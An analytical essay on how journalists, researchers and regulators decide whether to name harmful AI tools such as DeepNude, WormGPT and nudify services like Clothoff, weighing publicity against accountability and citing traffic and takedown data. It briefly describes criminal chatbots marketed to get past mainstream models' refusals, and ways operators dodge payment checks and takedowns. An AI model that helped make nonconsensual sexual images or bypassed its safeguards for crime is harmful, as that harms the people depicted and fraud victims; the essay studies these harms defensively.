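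Choosing better pictures would have spared the celebrities, but it would not have kept the crowd away from DeepNude's homepage, because readers needed only the name to find it. Bateyko and McCammon did not ask reporters to leave names out, but journalists covering later nudify services have had to decide whether to do so. Warning companies before publication could have made more difference. The developer was selling DeepNude from his own website, so the obvious companies to warn were the ones that hosted the site and handled his payments, though they might have ignored a private warning about an unknown product.

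### How a security company introduced WormGPT

*Hype vs. Reality*, a Trend Micro study by Sancho and Ciancaglini, reports that WormGPT's seller announced the chatbot in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language site popular with novice hackers. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* dates the launch to 28 June. The seller promised that WormGPT would help with crimes that ChatGPT refused to discuss.

SlashNext, a company that sells protection against fraudulent email, seems to have published the first report. Sivesind (2023), writing for the security site SecureWorld, dates it to 13 July. Daniel Kelley, a reformed criminal hacker who worked with the company, wrote it. The version republished as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023) names the tool but describes the forum only as a prominent one associated with cybercrime. Kelley asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an account manager into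 paying a fraudulent invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". He did not report comparing it with an email from an ordinary chatbot or testing it on anyone. The post ends by inviting readers to see a demonstration of SlashNext's product.

Kelley advised companies to train their staff and verify emails that mention wire transfers or come from outsiders posing as executives. This sensible advice applies to any scam email written with AI. Naming WormGPT helped the story, but readers did not need the name to follow the advice.

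*What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024) counted more than 100 news websites that covered WormGPT. Some of the coverage read like advertising. PC Gamer's *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals* put the monthly price in its headline and quoted the developer's pitch.

Criminals seem to have been less excited. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, by the security company Sophos, examined four criminal forums and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. The researchers could not tell whether WormGPT had helped with any real attack.

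Some evidence suggests that the publicity brought WormGPT an audience. On 21 July, *WormGPT* (Dissent, 2023) relayed a report that the tool's Telegram channel had gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week. That report credits the launch, not the news coverage, and many of the subscribers may have been researchers, journalists or curious onlookers. The maker later claimed about 200 paying customers, who would make up only about 4% of the channel's subscribers even if all of them came through it. According to Outpost24, the seller began advertising on a second, Russian-language forum on 14 July, the day after SlashNext's report. He may have been taking advantage of the attention or may have planned to expand anyway.

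### Why WormGPT closed

Brian Krebs, an American cybercrime reporter, investigated the seller instead of the software. On 8 August, Krebs on Security (2023) published the real name of the seller, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. Krebs had traced the seller's alias to an older nickname and then to public social media accounts. The programmer agreed to an interview and said that other coders had done most of the work, and that he was running the service to help the community, not for money.

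By then the makers had already complained, on their Telegram channel at the end of July, that the media had portrayed WormGPT unfairly. They called it "uncensored, not blackhat", meaning not intended for crime. The programmer told Krebs that he had begun to block requests about ransomware, financial crime and other subjects. The publicity had affected his statements to reporters more than his advertising to criminals. Krebs contrasted his account with the original advertisement, which had promised help with "all sorts of illegal stuff", and with forum posts from late July in which the seller still boasted that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

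WormGPT closed soon after Krebs's article, on 8 August according to Sancho and Ciancaglini or 9 August according to Outpost24. In the closing announcement, the makers named media attention as a key reason, according to Sophos. If so, the kind of attention mattered, because the seller had kept going through almost four weeks of stories about WormGPT but stopped within about a day of Krebs's article, which was about him.

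Fear of exposure may not have been the only reason for the closure. In July a customer had posted a link that let anyone use the chatbot without paying. Some customers had bought a year's access or more, and after the closure users on two forums called the project a scam. A seller who stops a service but keeps his customers' money has a motive to blame the press. Sophos also found a forum user who thought it best to avoid WormGPT because of all the media attention, so publicity probably drove away some of the more careful criminals.

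A commenter on Krebs's article took the opposite view, that the seller was thriving on publicity and would have given up long before if alarmed journalists had not driven up his sales. The first stories may well have brought him customers, but his sudden exit is hard to reconcile with the idea that all publicity was good for him.

### How WormGPT became a brand

According to Outpost24, people tried to buy the project moments after the seller announced its end, but nothing stopped other sellers from using the name without buying it. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* reported that a chatbot called WormGPT was on sale again by 2024. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) found two more versions, advertised by different sellers in October 2024 and February 2025. The first had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. CyberScoop was soon using "WormGPTs" as a general word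 for chatbots of this kind.

Another version of WormGPT went on sale in September 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 500 subscribers to that version's Telegram channel. The team argues that the original established "the blueprint, the demand and the brand" for its successors. By June 2026 the security company Rapid7 was calling the name a generic trademark. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the modern versions share no code with the original.

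DeepNude's name also became a common noun. Less than three months after Cole's article, CJR used "deepnudes" for fake nudes of celebrities, in an article advising reporters on how to avoid promoting such tools.

A new seller who uses a famous name doesn't have to explain the product or build a reputation. The name also helps swindlers. Baron and Wojtyla describe buyers who paid for supposedly criminal chatbots and then found that they refused illegal requests. In December 2026, Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reported that darknet sellers were still passing off ordinary, safe AI models as special hacking tools and overcharging for them. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) reported that subscriptions usually cost $20 to $50 and that the customers were beginners.

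Rapid7 says that some products sold under the WormGPT name help novices write fraudulent emails and working attack code. If most of the products were just ordinary chatbots, the name's fame might even protect people, because would-be criminals would lose money on them and gain very little. But nobody has published figures on how many customers get what they paid for.

Security companies have helped keep the WormGPT name known. Unit 42 and Rapid7 published the current price list of a tool called WormGPT, and Unit 42 also named a forum where the seller advertised. Defenders can learn from prices how cheap these tools have become, but a price range would show that just as well as a picture of the seller's own list.

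### Would imitators have appeared anyway?

| | DeepNude | WormGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Went on sale | 23 June 2019, or possibly March | 28 June 2023 |
| First prominent coverage | 26 June 2019 | 13 July 2023 |
| Closed | 27 June 2019 | 8 or 9 August 2023 |
| Copies or rivals | Copies online within weeks; Telegram bots by 2020 | One rival announced in March 2023; several more from 22 July |
| What outlasted the closure | Working copies of the program | The name |

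DeepNude's developer told Cole that if he did not make such a program, someone else would within a year. He had an obvious interest in believing this, but he was probably right that someone would have made one soon. The research he relied on was public, and The Verge notes that people had been making and trading fake nudes since before Photoshop. Some nudify service would almost certainly have appeared without his program or Cole's reporting.

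The Telegram bots, by contrast, used his software. Without it, their operators would have had to find or write something else, which might have taken months or longer. Cole's article probably made copying more likely by leading many people to download the program in its last hours on sale. But copying it took only one skilled person with one copy, and that person might have bought the program without reading about it on Motherboard.

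The disputed release date affects how much of DeepNude's spread can be attributed to the article. If DeepNude had been on sale since March, it had stayed obscure for three months, and the article looks like the reason it spread. If it went on sale on 23 June, the three days before the article are too few to show how far it would have spread without publicity. June seems more likely, because Cole gave an exact day while the site was still running, and the developer's later remark that he had created the project "months ago" could refer to writing the program rather than selling it.

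About 70% of users in the Telegram channels Sensity studied came from Russia and neighbouring countries, so most of them probably did not regularly read an American technology site. However, news of DeepNude had spread worldwide, and some may have first heard of it that way.

There is direct evidence that the idea behind WormGPT came before the publicity. Sancho and Ciancaglini found that on 30 March 2023, more than three months before SlashNext's report, a Hack Forums user claimed to be developing another malicious alternative to ChatGPT. This counts against Unit 42's claim that WormGPT established the demand. So does a chatbot that Sophos found on sale in 2026 under an unrelated name. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that its seller offered it as an alternative to tricking ChatGPT and Claude into breaking their rules.

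The burst of rivals in the summer of 2023 is harder to explain. It began on 22 July, nine days after SlashNext's report. The best-known rival was on sale about two weeks before WormGPT closed, so its seller was more likely copying WormGPT's success than filling the gap it left, although Baron and Wojtyla describe the rival as a replacement. Publicity is a plausible trigger for the burst, but ChatGPT was also inspiring new products of every kind that summer. Without a count of how many criminal chatbots sellers announced in an ordinary month before July, nobody can say how many of the rivals the coverage produced.

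The rivals' advertisements are better evidence of the publicity's effect. On 28 July one seller claimed that his tool outclassed WormGPT, and on 9 August another offered a cheap alternative to it. Those pitches worked only on customers who already knew WormGPT's name. Without the publicity, the sellers might still have entered the market, but they would have had to attract attention themselves.

The two cases therefore call for different kinds of restraint. People could download and keep DeepNude, so the most dangerous period was the day or so between the article and the program's withdrawal, and delaying the article could have shortened it. WormGPT ran on its makers' computers, and customers lost access when the makers switched it off. Imitators mainly took its name, which SlashNext could have left out of its report without weakening its advice.

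## How journalists and researchers decide whether to name nudify services

After DeepNude, journalists who found a nudify service had to decide whether to print its name. WIRED and MIT Technology Review have withheld names. Other outlets have named Clothoff, one of the best-known services, and traced the people or money behind such services. These outlets include Bellingcat, a group that investigates from public records; the German magazine Der Spiegel; and Indicator, a two-person publication on online deception. Research groups mostly withhold names, but some print other details that can lead a reader to a service.

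### Newsrooms that withhold names and newsrooms that print them

MIT Technology Review's *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos with a click* (2021) describes a website that put a person's face into a pornographic video. The magazine called the site "Y" and printed no screenshots or quotations from it, "to avoid driving traffic to the site". Leaving out quotations makes sense because a reader can find the page by searching for a distinctive slogan.

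Y went offline a day after the article appeared, according to Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain*. DeepNude, which Motherboard had named, also closed a day after its first major coverage. Two cases are limited evidence, but withholding Y's name evidently didn't keep the site online.

MIT Technology Review described Y as fairly obscure, with a small group of users, while Input reported an estimated 6.7 million visitors in the previous month. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If Input's figure is right, Y was well past any tipping point, though probably still unknown to most MIT Technology Review readers.

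Bellingcat took the opposite approach in February 2024, naming four nudify services, the companies listed on their pages and several people listed in company records. *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* connects Clothoff to the other three services, reporting that the four shared page designs, payment templates and servers, and sometimes redirected visitors to one another. It also reports that salespeople told customers to pay by buying video game items from particular sellers, which hid the real purchase from the payment companies.

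Names make an investigation like this much easier to check. Another reporter can look up the same company records and judge whether they support Bellingcat's conclusions. Without names, readers would have had to trust Bellingcat that the four services were connected.

But an investigator can also name the wrong person. Bellingcat named a businessman whose Estonian company appeared on Clothoff's main site. He did not reply before publication, but a year later he said that the site was using his company's name without permission, that the company had never owned the site or taken money from its users, and that he had helped the Guardian identify the people responsible. Bellingcat added his response to the article and left his name in.

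Bellingcat's other findings make his explanation at least possible. Clothoff's supposed chief executive was invented and shown in an AI-generated picture, and a video game site linked to the network had listed an affiliate of the accountancy firm EY that had no connection to the site. People who invent an executive may well use a real company's name without permission, so a name at the bottom of a web page is weak evidence. Ownership records for the companies whose accounts received Clothoff's payments are much stronger evidence, and Bellingcat had some of those.

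Press coverage can also make a service look respectable. A blog owner who had published an interview with Clothoff's "CEO" told Bellingcat he had assumed the company was credible because its website claimed coverage in the Guardian, the BBC and other major outlets. Bellingcat thought the claims were probably false. Any later article that named Clothoff, even a critical one, gave its operators real coverage to cite.

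Indicator also names Clothoff and has published screenshots from some nudify sites. Alexios Mantzarlis, who does much of its reporting on the subject, wrote in December 2025 that he was "sick and tired of writing about these awful websites". He carries on because the services reach millions of people and make millions of dollars. That is a good reason to cover the industry, but it doesn't explain why an article needs to name the services. Indicator puts much of its detailed analysis behind a paywall, which probably keeps out some casual readers, but Clothoff's name appears in the free part.

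### What researchers leave out

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), an academic paper on the technologies behind these images, leaves out direct links to sensitive sources to reduce traffic to the tools. The paper loses little by omitting them because it studies the role each kind of technology plays, such as helping customers discover a tool or collecting their payments, and those roles last longer than any particular website.

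Investigators at the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group that works from public sources, withhold more. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, leaves out bot names, identifiers and working links because they would help readers find the services. He also found public code that someone with little skill could use to build a nudify bot, and he reported that it existed without saying where. He advises journalists not to publish active identifiers, upload pictures of people who haven't consented or generate abusive images, and not to pay an operator unless they have a clear and lawful need.

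The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose not to test any of the tools for *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It thought that uploading even a picture with no person in it might help train a model, and that paying would fund the operators. Its researchers therefore could not judge how realistic the results were, but they also avoided writing what amounted to a product review, as Samantha Cole did when she tested DeepNude.

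The institute left working sites unnamed but printed its full list of search terms in an endnote. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), an earlier study from the same institute, printed three terms and compared how quickly different search engines led to a working tool. Publishing the terms lets other researchers repeat the test, and search companies can't easily dismiss a result that anyone can reproduce. Most of the terms are obvious enough that printing them probably does little harm. The comparison of search engines is more useful to a would-be customer, but it also puts the most pressure on the company whose search engine performs worst.

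Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, made a similar compromise in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report by Patane. The report does not name the services, states that Graphika did not test them, and redacts identifying details from many screenshots. But it quotes phrases and hashtags from the services' advertising, which a determined reader could search for. MIT Technology Review's rule against quotation would have prevented this.

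Researchers also have to think about their own welfare. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, offers guidance on studying nudification sites and warns that the work can harm researchers as well as the people in the pictures.

Withholding names also makes it harder to combine evidence. Graphika found a large advertising campaign for one prominent service, and Indicator measured the traffic of several named services. Outsiders can't tell whether the advertising raised the traffic because they don't know which service Graphika was watching. The research groups could solve this by sharing names privately.

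Leaving out a service's name does not always hide it. Patane and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue each describe a service that claims its marketing programme has paid $2.6 million to people who send it customers. Readers can guess that both reports describe the same service, and if anyone publishes that figure with a name, readers will be able to identify the service in both. An approximate figure would have protected the name better.

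### How visitors reach the ten largest sites

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites that turned photographs of real people into sexual images or videos. Together they had drawn an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month since December, and the largest had more than 9 million. These are estimates from the web analytics company SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The total seems to count each site's visitors separately, so someone who used three sites would be counted three times.

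The institute compares its total with Graphika's figure of 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023, and concludes that the market appears to have grown. It probably has, but some of the increase comes from the institute counting more than five times as many sites.

The institute also looked at how visitors arrived at the ten largest sites, which received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

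| Route | Visits | Share | How a newspaper reader could arrive this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Types in the address after reading the name |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Searches for the name |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Clicks a link in an article or on a page discussing it |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Clicks a link posted under a shared article |
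| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Recognises the name in a later advertisement |

These figures don't show how much traffic news coverage brings, because news has no row of its own. A reader who learned a service's name from an article could be counted in any row, most likely the first two, and so could people who had never read about it. Direct visitors also include regular customers who have bookmarked a site, and these customers may make up most of that row.

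To measure the effect of coverage, researchers would need to know how many people searched for a service by name instead of using a general term, how many were first-time visitors, and whether either number jumped after an article appeared. SimilarWeb's customers can sometimes get figures for individual search terms, but the institute did not publish any.

Some articles clearly send customers to these sites. The institute found that articles recommending nudify tools, with links, ranked near the top of results on all three search engines it tested, including one article on a crochet website. People looking for a service can therefore find one without a serious newspaper's help. A newspaper article that names a service is more likely to affect readers who weren't looking for one, or to show those who were which service is the biggest.

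Puglielli and Craanen provide some evidence that publicity raises interest. After Motherboard's article about DeepNude, weekly mentions of the program on a 4chan board peaked at 4,705. In August 2021 a British MP called for a ban on another nudify service, and Google searches for it and similar products rose sharply. Many of those searchers may have been curious or worried. The 4chan figure is more troubling because people used that board to request sexual images, and after DeepNude was withdrawn from sale, they had a reason to ask someone who already had a copy.

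Even victims can draw attention to the tools by speaking out. According to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, a surge in mentions on the blogging site Tumblr in early 2023 followed a woman's post about her own experience. Puglielli and Craanen trace the surge to a later post criticising the tools. Because a count of mentions includes critics as well as customers, the surge may have come mostly from people who agreed with the criticism.

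### Did publicity double Clothoff's traffic?

Clothoff was already large when Bellingcat wrote about it. The four linked services had received tens of millions of visits in four months, and Spanish police were investigating images of under-age girls that someone had made with Clothoff. Bellingcat may still have introduced it to some new people.

The sharpest rise on record came later. Indicator reported that Clothoff's main web address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

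A 17-year-old from New Jersey had sued the company she held responsible for Clothoff, and news outlets named the service in their headlines that October. Fox News ran *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*, and India Weekly ran *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images* on 17 October.

If the lawsuit caused the whole increase, and Clothoff's traffic stayed at its old average until 17 October, daily visits would then have had to triple and stay at that level to bring the month's total to 1.98 million. News coverage might do that, but the traffic could also have risen over the summer, before anyone read about the lawsuit. Daily figures would probably show which happened, but Indicator published only a monthly total and compared it with a period that ended in May.

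Growth in the whole market doesn't explain the increase. Combined traffic to ten of the top sites Indicator tracks rose only 4% in six months, to just over 10 million visits. If Clothoff was one of the ten, total traffic to the other nine must have fallen by roughly 7%. This estimate is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but it suggests that something particular to Clothoff caused the increase.

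Publicity could explain a rise in Indicator's count for Clothoff, but so could a change of web address. Bellingcat had found many near-identical copies of the four services at different addresses, some of which redirected visitors to others. If Clothoff's operators lost one address and directed its visitors to the main one, the count would rise even if Clothoff had gained no customers.

The earlier average may also have been unusually low. New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reported that Clothoff had more than 3 million users in November 2024. That figure counts users rather than visits, and it may come from a different method. If the two figures are roughly comparable, Clothoff lost most of its traffic that winter and had only partly recovered by October. Reporters had been naming Clothoff since long before the drop, so publicity alone can't explain both the drop and the partial recovery.

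Advertising might have helped. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements that Meta ran for 11 nudify tools between 10 September and early December 2025, but does not say whether any were for Clothoff. Patane described a network of about 45,000 X accounts that posted more than 74,000 promotions for one service between April 2025 and February 2026, but he did not name the service. The busiest accounts he examined got almost no response to their posts.

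Display advertising and social media together brought in about 6% of visits to the ten largest sites. At that rate, they would account for only about 125,000 of Clothoff's 1.98 million visits, far less than the increase. This probably understates the effect of advertising, since people who see an advertisement may look up the service later. Patane also found that some Facebook advertisements led through an intermediate page before reaching the service, and those visits might count under another heading.

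Search is harder to rule out as a cause of Clothoff's rise. Between August and October 2025, Patane found Google results that led to promotional documents for nudify and similar services on dozens of university and government websites. Marketers had apparently planted the documents there because search engines rank those sites highly. The timing fits Clothoff's rise, but nobody outside Graphika can tell which services benefited.

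The lawsuit coverage probably brought Clothoff some visitors in October, but the published figures can't show how much of the increase it caused. Indicator and Bellingcat could not have prevented that coverage by withholding the name. Someone suing the maker of a tool has to identify the tool, and reporters can then take the name from the court papers. Regulators and prosecutors also have to decide whether to name a service in their announcements.

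### What publication achieved, and what private questions achieved

Clothoff and the linked services lost several ways of collecting money because of Bellingcat's investigation. PayPal deleted an account after Bellingcat asked about it, a Stripe account stopped working, and a shopfront disguised as a computer repair business went offline after Bellingcat contacted Shopify. Patreon suspended another account. The games marketplace G2A suspended two sellers and said it was reporting them to the authorities.

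All of this happened because Bellingcat had contacted the companies while preparing the story. The companies needed the details of particular accounts, and would have needed them even if Bellingcat had not named Clothoff publicly. Only one company in the article, a site for trading video game items, announced after publication that it had closed Clothoff's account.

Indicator works in much the same way. In its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, it says that it contacts platforms before publishing, that they usually remove the advertisements and apps quickly, and that no company has ever disputed its findings. Newsrooms use award entries to present their work favourably, but a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) describes a similar response from Google, which said it was removing advertisements for undressing apps after reviewing the examples in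 question.

Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* claims a role in Meta's decision to sue the company behind a network of nudify services. The claim is plausible because the lawsuit followed Mantzarlis's count of the company's advertisements. But Meta gave a different reason for suing, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

The lawsuit did not stop other advertisers. Indicator found 9,156 advertisements that autumn, more than 100 a day, which brought its total for the year to over 25,000. Indicator may have become better at finding them, so the numbers don't prove that the problem grew, but they do show that Meta was still selling space to nudify services months after it went to court. Public reporting was useful because it let readers see that Meta had not kept its promise, and for that purpose naming Meta mattered more than naming the services.

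WIRED's investigation of Telegram is a better test of whether the public needs to know a service's name. In 2024 WIRED identified at least 50 bots that claimed to make explicit images or videos. According to Jarvis, the bots' own pages displayed a total of more than 4 million monthly users, though some people probably used several bots. Telegram deleted the bots after WIRED asked about them, and WIRED did not publish their names.

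So a newsroom can get services removed without naming them in public. An ordinary private complaint might not have worked, because Telegram knew that the questions came from a magazine preparing a story. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue takes WIRED's findings as a sign that Telegram removes such bots only when the media alert it.

Questions from the press have not always been enough to get a response from Telegram, which had not answered The Verge's questions about the DeepNude bots when that article appeared in 2020. Telegram may have had more reason to respond by the time WIRED wrote. Jarvis describes a scandal in South Korea in the year of WIRED's article, in which people used Telegram to share fake sexual images of students and teachers from more than 500 schools and universities. Telegram cooperated there only after public pressure. The threat of bad publicity therefore seems to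 have led Telegram to delete the bots, and WIRED could make that threat without advertising any of them.

Publishing a service's name can help in ways that a private message can't. Parents and teachers may recognise the name on a child's phone, and a lawyer may find other victims of the same operator. Most importantly, an investigator who wants to show who profits has to give readers enough evidence to judge the accusation, as Bellingcat did. These are good reasons to print a name in some articles, but they don't apply to a story about a platform's failure to remove advertisements.

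### How services return after takedowns

Neither approach keeps services away for long. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that new Telegram bots quickly replaced those that Telegram removed after WIRED's questions. Some operators prepare for removal by linking to a backup bot or website in the bot's description. The institute also found web articles that recommend such bots and are updated as bots disappear.

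Jarvis found bots with nearly identical names and consecutive numbers, and suggests that the numbers indicate how many earlier bots Telegram had removed. That may be right, though an operator could also run several numbered bots at once. His evidence about websites is stronger. Some appeared to direct users to a new bot when the old one was unavailable, so an operator could keep its customers after losing a bot. Users in Britain could not open many of these websites directly, but in every case Jarvis tested, they could get in through a virtual private network, which routes a connection through another country.

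Operators can also stay in business after losing a website. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue closely examined 28 of the 181 sites in its study, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each seemed to have a common owner. If an article names one site and a hosting company removes that site, visitors may end up at another with the same owner.

For this reason, it may be more useful to name the companies that many services rely on. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify sites for Indicator in July 2025, which also led to a threat of a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates. They found that 62 of the sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. Thred's *AI ‘nudify’ websites are reportedly making millions* cites Indicator's estimate that the 85 sites together earn up to $36 million a year. If one large supplier refused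 to serve them, many would have to make changes at once. Naming a supplier such as Cloudflare also doesn't direct readers to a nudify site.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a similar concentration in 2026, with Cloudflare serving 104 of the 181 sites it studied. It stresses that nothing suggests the suppliers know what these customers do, so an article about suppliers should say that they may not know about the abuse. It also warns that operators can move quickly to other providers, which means suppliers would have to act together for the pressure to last.

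As with WormGPT, a nudify service's name can help new sellers after the service has closed, which is another reason to withhold it. Puglielli and Craanen found sellers using the names of defunct tools to advertise new ones, including one who asked readers on X whether they remembered DeepNude. They also found a working, identical replacement for the service the British MP had wanted to ban.

Removals from the app stores are the best sign that repeated reporting can have a lasting effect. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 100 nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores. According to the group's *Dangerous by Design*, Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen after the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted them. The group later found more, and Apple removed another 15 and Google another seven.

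In March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find nudify apps in both app stores by searching for common terms, but in June the same searches returned none. The searches would have missed apps marketed as ordinary photo editors, face-swapping tools or clothes changers, which the institute found users recommending to one another for nudifying photos.

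## How regulators and prosecutors name or withhold nudify services

Public bodies have less freedom than newspapers to withhold names, because people need to see how officials use their powers. Even so, three that have acted against nudify services since 2024 have made different choices. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, withholds the names of both the service and its operator. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has published both. San Francisco's City Attorney names the operators but not their sites.

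### What each body publishes

On 8 September 2025 eSafety (2025) announced a formal warning to a British technology company whose services Australian pupils had used to make fake sexual images of classmates. eSafety withheld the company's name "to avoid promoting it and its services".

eSafety's public register, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, names some companies that broke its rules, including Roblox and Telegram, but the entries for nudify providers read "Name withheld on public safety grounds". eSafety also publishes legal documents with the names blanked out. For example, a *Direction to comply* (2026) dated 19 May explains how the provider may challenge the order without identifying the provider.

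Ofcom generally names the companies it investigates when it opens a case, for transparency and accountability, according to its *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance*. The guidance allows exceptions for particularly sensitive cases and for publicity that could hurt third parties. Once Ofcom makes a final decision, section 149 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* says it "must publish details identifying the person" responsible, unless it considers the details confidential or otherwise not appropriate for publication. The section doesn't mention the name of the website.

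Ofcom named both Itai Tech and its nudify site when it opened an investigation into the company in May 2025, before it had found any breach. It named both again that November, when it fined the company for failing to check users' ages (Ofcom, 2025).

A month before opening that case, Ofcom had chosen not to name a suicide forum or its provider in *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025). In its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2025), Ofcom explained that its staff saw a significant risk that naming the forum would drive traffic to it. The same argument applies to a nudify site. Ofcom may not have considered it when it named Itai Tech because it was treating the investigation as an age-check case, and it announced the investigation together with one into an ordinary pornography site.

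San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu announced a lawsuit against the owners of 16 sites in *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The public version of his *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) names five companies and one individual, and calls the owners he had not yet identified "Doe", but it leaves a blank wherever a site's name would appear. The aim was to avoid sending traffic to the sites, according to *San Francisco Sues Websites Over Non-Consensual AI Nudes*, a San Francisco Chronicle article republished by GovTech.

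There was another good reason to leave the names blank. Chiu's lawyers recorded which of the 16 sites would make fake nudes of children as well as adults, and nine would. If the complaint had included the names, offenders could have used it to find those sites.

### How far redaction protected Itai Tech's sites

The Itai Tech case shows that a redaction can still hide a lot after a company is publicly named. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney accused Itai Tech of running at least four nudify sites from a registered office in Norwich, England. In the first half of that year, three of the sites received 26.6 million, 15.5 million and 14.4 million visits, and the fourth received 133,924. Together they accounted for about a quarter of the traffic to the sites in the lawsuit.

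Nine months later, Ofcom published the company's name alongside the name of one of its sites. From then on, anyone who read the San Francisco complaint and searched for "Itai Tech" could find a nudify service within minutes. News coverage made this easier. For example, The Independent's *AI deepfake 'nudification' site fined £50,000 over age check failures* repeated the site's name.

Because of the redaction, readers still can't tell whether the site Ofcom named is one of the four in the complaint, so at least three addresses remain hidden. They also can't tell which of the company's sites would accept a photograph of a child.

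Even without Ofcom's announcement, a determined reader had other clues. Bellingcat had found nudify services that listed a company on their own pages, so searching for a company's name can lead to its site. The complaint also quotes the sites' slogans, while MIT Technology Review avoided quoting those of the site it called "Y". A reporter can paraphrase a slogan, but Chiu's lawyers had a reason to quote them, because promising nudes of "anyone" undercuts any claim that a site requires consent. The exact visit counts are harder to justify, because someone with access to the same traffic data could match them to particular sites.

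The redaction therefore did little to stop people already looking for a nudify service, who had easier ways to find one. It did more to keep the names from people who came across the lawsuit in the news. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, for instance, reported that the public copy left out the sites' names, and quoted a slogan with the site's name removed.

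The BBC's *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech had applied to remove itself from the British register of companies. If a company dissolves, its name is less useful to anyone trying to hold the operators responsible, but a new owner can still use the site's name to attract customers.

### What happened after each body acted

The British company withdrew three services from Australia about eleven weeks after eSafety announced its warning. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a record of regulatory decisions, dates the withdrawal announcement to 27 November 2025. According to eSafety, the services had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month.

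eSafety (2026) reported that the services had relaunched by May 2026 under a new owner, with mandatory age checks and other safety measures. Age checks may keep schoolchildren out, but they don't stop an adult from uploading a colleague's photograph.

eSafety was by then pursuing a provider based in Argentina, whose service was attracting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month after a sharp rise over the previous six months. That period began at about the time the first three services withdrew, so some of their users may have moved to it. eSafety's decision not to name the service evidently didn't prevent the rise.

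The provider had ignored eSafety's first approach. After the formal direction in May, it withdrew that service and two associated ones, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026), published on 26 June. In its announcement, *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, eSafety said that the country's seven most widely used nudify services had withdrawn or taken measures to comply. One of the seven, however, had only promised to comply within three weeks.

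Itai Tech blocked British users shortly after Ofcom opened its investigation on 9 May 2025. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) gives the later dates. The company ignored a request for information in June and answered only after Ofcom's provisional decision in September. On 20 November Ofcom fined it £50,000 over age checks, taking the block into account, and £5,000 for answering late. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

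The block also affected how risky it was to name the site. When Ofcom first named it, in May, British readers could still open it. By November they would have needed a virtual private network to do so, though readers in other countries may not have.

San Francisco has the longest list of results. In *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), City Attorney Chiu announced on 2 June that one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. Ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Some domain registrars had helped take sites down, and Chiu's office could deal with them directly without publishing the sites' addresses.

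By February 2026 a second defendant had settled and the count had risen to 11, according to Mantzarlis's interview with Chiu (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). Chiu expected default judgments, which courts can issue against defendants who don't respond, against Itai Tech and two other companies. Itai Tech had paid a fine to Ofcom but apparently wasn't contesting a lawsuit that could shut its sites down.

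### Why the results do not show which policy works better

The Australian withdrawals show that a regulator can get a service to leave a country without publicly naming the service. Naming the company might still have made it leave sooner or made its services harder to sell to a new owner.

Ofcom's case can't settle this either. Itai Tech's name became public at the same time as the investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the company blocked British users because of the publicity or because it feared a fine. Blocking them was also an easy way to reduce its legal risk while still serving other countries.

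The three bodies also had different aims and powers. eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and tell search engines to remove a service from their results. Ofcom was enforcing age checks, and a nudify service could in principle stay open by adopting them. Chiu wanted to shut the sites down. Adding up the services each body dealt with would therefore treat a promise to check ages, a block on users in one country and a permanent closure as the same result.

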